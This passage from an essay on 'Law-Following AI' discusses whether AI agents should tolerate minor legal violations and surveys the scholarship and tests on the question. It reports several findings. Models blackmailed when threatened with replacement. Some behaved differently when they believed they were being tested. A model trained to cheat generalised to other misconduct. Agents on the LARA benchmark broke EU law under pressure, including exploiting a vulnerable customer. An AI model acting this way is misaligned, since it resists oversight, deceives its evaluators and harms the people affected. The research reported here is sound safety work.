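| Public website | 1 in 20 | $250 | Buys the licence |
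| Public website, photographer's name cropped out | 1 in 200 | $25 | Copies it |

The henchman buys the licence only when the chance of getting caught exceeds 1 in 100, and it can often lower that chance by hiding what it did. In a footnote, the authors mention the philosopher David Luban's distinction between Holmes's bad man and a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay the fine and obstructs anyone who tries to collect it. They say a henchman is closer to the very bad man.

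An LFAI would first determine whether copyright is among the laws it must follow, which the article leaves open. If it is, the agent would check the website's licence terms and consider whether fair use applies. Fair use might well apply if the slide discusses the photograph itself, and the decision would then depend on how much legal risk the agent is allowed to take. If the picture is only decoration, copying it is much more likely to be illegal, and the agent may use it only if its designers allow it to break clear rules. The agent would not consider the chance of getting caught at any of these steps.

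The agent could also spend a few seconds finding a free picture. Many small violations at a computer have a legal alternative that takes an agent almost no effort, since tedious tasks like reading licence terms don't bore it. That makes leniency harder to justify for the agent than for the florist, who may have no legal place to stop the van.

O'Keefe and his co-authors also acknowledge Lessig's concern that controlling behaviour through code can be too restrictive in copyright. An LFAI that refused every unlicensed use of a picture would refuse some uses that the law permits.

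### Predicting a court's ruling

The article considers letting the agent rely on its own legal judgment to decide whether fair use applies, but warns that the agent could reach radically unorthodox conclusions and that acting on them might destabilise the legal order. It finds it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, O'Keefe imagined an agent consulting a hundred AI lawyers, each trained to imitate a different district judge, and combining their opinions in less than a minute.

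Read literally, Holmes's definition of legal duty would mean that this method excuses any violation that never reaches a court. He wrote that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction that someone who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by a court's judgment. The driver doing 34 on an empty road would then have no duty to slow down, because no court will ever hear of it.

"Law-Following AI" does not discuss that case, but it limits what an agent may count when it makes its prediction. The agent may not assume that it could bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to pardon it. These things might change the outcome, but they don't seem to bear on whether the conduct is legal. The pardon is the most useful example here because a pardon is lawful, yet the conduct was still a crime. A police officer's decision to ignore a slightly speeding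 van is similar.

It seems to follow that an LFAI should judge legality by how a court would rule if it heard the case, and ignore the chance that no court ever will. The driver would lose that case, and so would the office worker if the photograph is only decoration. If an LFAI could treat conduct as legal because the law against it goes unenforced, it would start to reason like a henchman. The article quotes the legal scholar Albert Alschuler's warning that, once people adopt the bad man's perspective, "the assumption that easily evaded law is not law becomes routine".

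At least one exception exists, because some legal systems let a judge dismiss a charge when the offence is too trivial to deserve a conviction. An agent that predicts such a dismissal is predicting a real legal ruling, and could reasonably rely on that prediction.

Prediction also has little to draw on when a rule rarely comes before a court. The article notes that this is true of some rules binding the executive branch, and it is probably true of pictures in internal slide decks. The article also seeks a way to tell whether an agent is interpreting the law in good faith or rationalising. An agent whose user wants the photograph has a reason to find that fair use applies. O'Keefe told Frazier and DiResta that he didn't know what the correct answers would be for training an agent on this task.

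"Law-Following AI" also raises the concern that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every LFAI at once, and suggests that randomly chosen panels of judges hear disputes about the law governing these agents. Among people, tolerated violations partly protect against this problem. If a judge made a strange ruling about slide decks, most offices would never hear of it and would carry on as before, whereas agents designed to track the law might all change their behaviour the next morning.

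### Liability and the choice of setting

If an LFAI does use the photograph illegally, by mistake or because its designers allow small breaches, somebody may have to pay the photographer. O'Keefe and his co-authors call this a separate question and do not answer it. The duties they propose all concern henchmen, because they aim to get people to adopt LFAIs rather than to prevent all lawbreaking by agents. The office worker's company would therefore not breach those duties by using an LFAI that occasionally infringes copyright. Other law would determine whether the company owed the photographer anything.

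This matters more if designers deliberately permit small violations. If using an LFAI protected the company from claims, the photographer would bear the cost of leniency he never agreed to. If it did not, the company would have to pay for the developer's choice.

How often such cases arise depends on who has to use an LFAI. The research agenda leaves this open too, and the possibilities range from requiring LFAIs in a few sensitive government jobs to banning even the development or possession of AI henchmen. If the requirement covers only agents that run prisons or investigate citizens, strictness about small rules has few drawbacks and may be worthwhile, since a minor breach by a prison warden can matter a good deal to a prisoner. If it covers every private agent, someone will have to decide how strictly agents must follow minor rules, such as those about parking and photographs.

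O'Keefe said in the interview that he was not convinced people have a large liberty interest in owning AI henchmen, although he respected those who disagreed. He expected society to cope with private henchmen as long as their abilities stay near human level. He noted that no country has zero crime and that states make different trade-offs between crime and liberty.

O'Keefe and his co-authors leave so much undecided because they want a "minimally viable" policy that prevents the worst outcomes without stopping people from experimenting with agents, and they expect courts and legislatures to fix the rest later. More than forty scholars took up their research agenda at the 2025 workshop, according to its proceedings. Developers can't wait for the answers in the same way, because an agent has to decide whether to copy a photograph when someone asks it to.

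## Responses and tests since the article appeared

Participants at the Cambridge workshop in August 2025 shared the article's worry about perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law. Lawfare gives two examples from a talk by the legal scholar Jakob Merane. AI cameras in Devon and Cornwall caught 590 people without seatbelts, and Zurich scrapped a speed camera after it had issued millions in fines.

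Those drivers faced fines, but an agent that obeys the rules would not, so data protection offers a closer comparison. Regulators enforce the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, selectively. Researchers have studied what would happen if software monitored every website for breaches. Websites would have to follow rules that are now rarely enforced, even where legislators never intended such aggressive use of them. Much the same would happen if the agents building the websites refused to break the rules.

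According to the proceedings, an LFAI's obedience should probably not be perfect, at least for many laws. This is hardly independent support for the 2025 article, since O'Keefe, Tay and Winter helped write the proceedings and the source cited is Custers's paper, which the article had already used. The proceedings add little about which laws an agent should follow, apart from the firmer case for government agents.

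Participants asked whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who goes by a law's words, or a purposivist, who also considers the law's purpose. Purposivism helps more with vague rules than with the clear ones that people routinely break. Even a purposivist judge would convict a driver for harmless speeding, since the posted limit leaves little to interpret.

Common practice matters more under the many laws that demand only reasonable care. In one study that Lawfare describes, people judging negligence gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness, and language models showed the same bias. An agent with this bias might excuse carelessness because it is common. Some scholars think the human standard is too low for AI. Under one proposal, an AI would be unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing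 the same thing. That standard would rise as agents improved, but it counts only injuries, so it would not cover a van that double-parks and hurts nobody.

### Can designers make compliance last?

The month after the workshop, Hernandez Delgado (2025), an independent researcher, accepted the legal half of the proposal but doubted the technical half in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. O'Keefe and his co-authors had found no precedent except slavery for duties without rights. Hernandez Delgado offered milder comparisons. Spanish law recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and the communities of owners in a block of flats, which have their own tax numbers and can be sued or fined. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a kind of investment fund, work similarly. The match isn't exact, since these bodies hold assets and have standing in court, which look much like rights.

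On this model, an AI agent could have money set aside, perhaps part of its computing budget, from which a court could collect fines. In principle, this fund could cover the florist's van's parking tickets. That would compensate the city for occasional breaches, but it would do nothing about the agent O'Keefe fears, which avoids tickets by hiding what it does.

Hernandez Delgado mainly objects that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably follow any constraint, legal or moral. She cites experiments in which Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Every major model did something harmful, such as blackmail, in at least some runs, and direct instructions not to do so reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it. In another study she cites, five of 25 models behaved measurably differently depending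 on whether they thought they were being tested. She therefore fears "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law only when it thinks someone is watching.

She also reports a more encouraging result from researchers in Luxembourg, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts. But the violations were blatant, and refusing to help someone target civilians requires much less legal judgment than deciding whether a picture in a slide deck is fair use.

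Two of her arguments bear on minor violations, though she doesn't apply them to such violations. She argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for loopholes. She also argues that an agent trained on the law's spirit must work out the purpose of each rule, which brings back the moral reasoning O'Keefe hoped to avoid. If so, an LFAI that tolerates harmless speeding is partly a value-aligned AI. She probably overstates the second point, since judges often infer a law's purpose from its text and history without settling any large moral question. Still, somebody would have to decide which breaches defeat a law's purpose.

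Her other argument is that an agent that learns to break small laws might become more willing to break large ones. Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, trained a model on data showing how to cheat at a programming task, and it then did worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. Nobody seems to know whether the same would happen with parking violations. A model that learns "stopping for two minutes is allowed here" may treat that as part of the rule, and so learn nothing about cheating.

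Hernandez Delgado expects some breaches. She compares agents to a generally law-abiding professional who occasionally commits a violation and faces a system that detects and punishes it. O'Keefe's relaxed remarks about jaywalking sound similar, but he was suggesting that designers might permit some violations, while she is predicting failures and asking regulators to prepare for them. The benchmark she proposes would measure how often an agent refuses unlawful requests and how often it wrongly refuses lawful ones, so refusing to double-park would count as a correct response.

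### Small acts at a large scale

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe and Iason Gabriel, surveyed research on using law to guide AI. They call legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour. They also point out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them with superhuman intelligence, speed or scale. For example, large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around the rules that stop people from manipulating financial markets.

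Kolt and colleagues conclude that laws written for people may be inadequate for AI and may need amending. They don't conclude that agents should obey existing laws more strictly than people do, but that is a natural extension of their argument for violations that authorities tolerate. Authorities can overlook an offence partly because there is a limit to how often people commit it, and agents could commit it far more often.

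If an office worker copies the photograph she wants for a slide deck, the photographer loses at most a $50 licence fee. If agents made ten million slide decks a year and used an unlicensed picture in one of every hundred, they would make 100,000 copies, worth up to $5 million in licences, although many of those users would never have paid. These figures are invented, but losses on that scale would matter to any photographer.

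Double-parking adds up in the same way. Forty vans that each stop for two minutes can block a lane for eighty minutes a day. A human driver may do it only when he's late and feels bold, while an agent with permission would do it at every stop where it saved time. Driving at 34 on an empty road is different, because a thousand vans doing it on separate empty roads may cause little more harm per trip than one. The argument from scale is therefore a reason to make agents stricter than people mainly about offences whose harm accumulates, not about every minor rule.

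The survey's reasons for leniency are largely the same as those in the works on perfect enforcement that the 2025 article cites. Kolt and colleagues, for example, mention a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law and so won't speed in a medical emergency. They also note that the law sometimes excuses violations on grounds of necessity. This weakens the example, because in such cases an LFAI could speed to the hospital without special permission to break the law.

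In favour of strictness, they warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. They add that holding AI to laws made for people might slow agents down enough for humans to monitor them and step in. Their own example of a law-abiding agent is stricter about copyright than many people who build websites, since it must respect licences and may not reproduce protected material without permission.

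Legislators have so far drawn on human law in regulating AI mainly for serious offences. Recent AI safety laws in California and New York, the survey notes, refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but neither list covers minor violations like those in the florist example.

*Superintelligence and Law* (March 2026) raises a difficulty with leaving minor violations to the authorities. A city that has overlooked speeding by human drivers can start ticketing them if it becomes a serious problem. But threats of punishment may not deter AI agents, whose motivations may differ greatly from ours, and the most capable agents may be impossible to shut down. If fines don't work on agents, a tolerance adopted for convenience would be harder to withdraw. Fining the florist would presumably still work, as long as she could change her agent's settings.

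None of this work directly discusses tolerated violations at much length. The workshop paper, Hernandez Delgado, and Kolt and colleagues each give the subject a few sentences or a paragraph, and O'Keefe contributed to two of the three.

### How current agents behave

While scholars debated how strictly AI agents should follow the law, a test showed that agents already on sale were very lax about it. The Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, released the test, called LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents), on 27 May 2026. It puts a model to work in a simulated business, with tools such as email and customer records, and gives it instructions it can't carry out without breaking EU law. A second AI plays the user and supplies the results of the agent's actions, steering the conversation towards the violation. Three more AI models then read the transcript alongside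 the law and decide whether the agent complied.

Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes more than 3,000 runs with twelve models and ten scenarios, each based on a provision of the GDPR or the EU's AI Act. Average compliance ranged from 7 percent to 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, and the only European model, from Mistral, scored 12 percent. Human reviewers, including lawyers, agreed with the AI judges' verdicts 96.7 percent of the time.

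In two scenarios, every run ended in a violation. In one, a team leader asked for an overview of his engineers' engagement based on their workplace messages, and the agents supplied it although the AI Act prohibits inferring employees' emotions this way. In the other, the agent was told to sell every customer an upgrade, and an elderly customer was worried about routine notifications from her device. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might contribute the extra €13 for the upgrade.

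These are mostly serious matters. In the scenario closest to a petty violation, a user asks an assistant to pass itself off as human while booking a dental appointment. Many people would consider this harmless, and Aithos found that the models broke every provision tested, including this one, in a majority of runs. But they violated the gravest provisions most consistently, engaging in practices that the AI Act bans outright, such as social scoring and exploiting vulnerable people, in 80 percent of runs. A sensible human employee who bends small rules would presumably break the gravest ones least often, although some of the graver violations may also have been harder for the models to recognise.

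LARA measures how agents behave under pressure, so its rates don't predict how often they break the law in ordinary use. The agents also had no instructions to obey EU law. Aithos tested the effect of such instructions in a later post, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*. By then it had tested eighteen models, and the range was 14 to 56 percent. When the instructions named the jurisdiction, quoted the law and gave examples of what to avoid, average compliance rose from 31 to 44 percent, and the best model reached about 70 percent.

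A reader objected that the title is misleading because the company deploying the agent in these tests both orders an illegal act and forbids illegality. Someone replied that this could easily happen if the legal department wrote one instruction and the marketing department another. The objection is fair, since the title suggests that agents break the law on their own initiative. But it matters less for law-following AI (LFAI), because an LFAI is meant to refuse illegal orders from its principal. Nobody designed these models as LFAIs, and the results suggest that a deployer can't turn them into LFAIs just by writing better instructions.

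An agent may also pick up lax habits from its surroundings. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of agents that buy supplies under environmental rules, found that compliance depended on the rules but also on managers' preferences, peers' behaviour and urgent deadlines. People come to tolerate minor violations similarly. If the florist's agent has to deliver by noon and knows that every other van on the street double-parks, it might start double-parking too, even though nobody designed it to.

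Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt asked why models might obey the law in the first place. Their method, which Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026) summarised in August, adapts a survey by the psychologist Tom Tyler, the author of *Why People Obey the Law*. Tyler looked at four possible reasons for compliance: fear of punishment, personal morality, the disapproval of peers and a sense of obligation to obey. Sachdeva and Kolt put versions of his questions to nine AI models in three studies:

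- When the models answered as human respondents, their attitudes were broadly similar to those of Tyler's average respondent, except that they differed sharply from one another on the obligation to obey.
- When the researchers assigned them a race, gender or other background, their attitudes changed substantially. They often exaggerated patterns that Tyler had found among people and sometimes reproduced stereotypes.
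- When the models answered as AIs doing tasks that AIs can really do, all of them reported near-complete compliance. Some expressed a strong sense of obligation to the law, while others were more neutral.

Tyler's original survey was largely about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and illegal parking, so a close adaptation would cover the very violations that people tolerate. But the published summary doesn't list the offences Sachdeva and Kolt used or separate petty from serious ones. The near-complete compliance is also self-reported by the models. LARA's results are a good reason not to take such reports at face value, even though it tested different laws under heavy pressure. AI companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

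### The developers' own rules

Most AI companies' usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. According to Aithos' follow-up, only OpenAI and Anthropic publish commitments about how the model itself will behave. In the same post, Aithos compares each model's conduct in LARA with its maker's rules. Violations ranged from 2 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3, though these figures come from AI judges alone and the policies are often vague. No model complied with EU law nearly as well as Claude complied with Anthropic's rules. This is awkward for O'Keefe and his co-authors, who prefer law to developers' values because they consider legislatures more legitimate.

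OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires the company's models to comply with applicable laws, as Kolt and colleagues report. Taken literally, that duty covers the unlicensed use of a photograph as well as fraud. The October 2025 edition also prohibits any use of the models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to follow a chain of command rather than decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. Letting models decide that way would put OpenAI in the position of judging morality for everyone, a concern close to O'Keefe's complaint about value-alignment.

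Anthropic relies more on character. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company rewrote in January 2026, addresses the model directly and describes it in words usually used for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". The 2023 version borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but Kolt and colleagues note that the new one no longer incorporates such texts. A model trained to use good judgment might treat double-parking more lightly than fraud, as most decent people do. Its leniency would then come from Anthropic's idea of good judgment rather than from a legislature.

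### From private agents to government

O'Keefe has lately written more about the state than about private agents. Publications listed on his LawAI page include *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, from May 2026, and *Suspicious Minds*, a November commentary on how AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) begins with a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. Much of the debate that followed was about what the government may use AI for. O'Keefe also proposes a procedural check, under which the executive branch would need approval from Congress before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Such a vote would let legislators decide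 which laws a government AI agent must follow, and how strictly, before it starts work.
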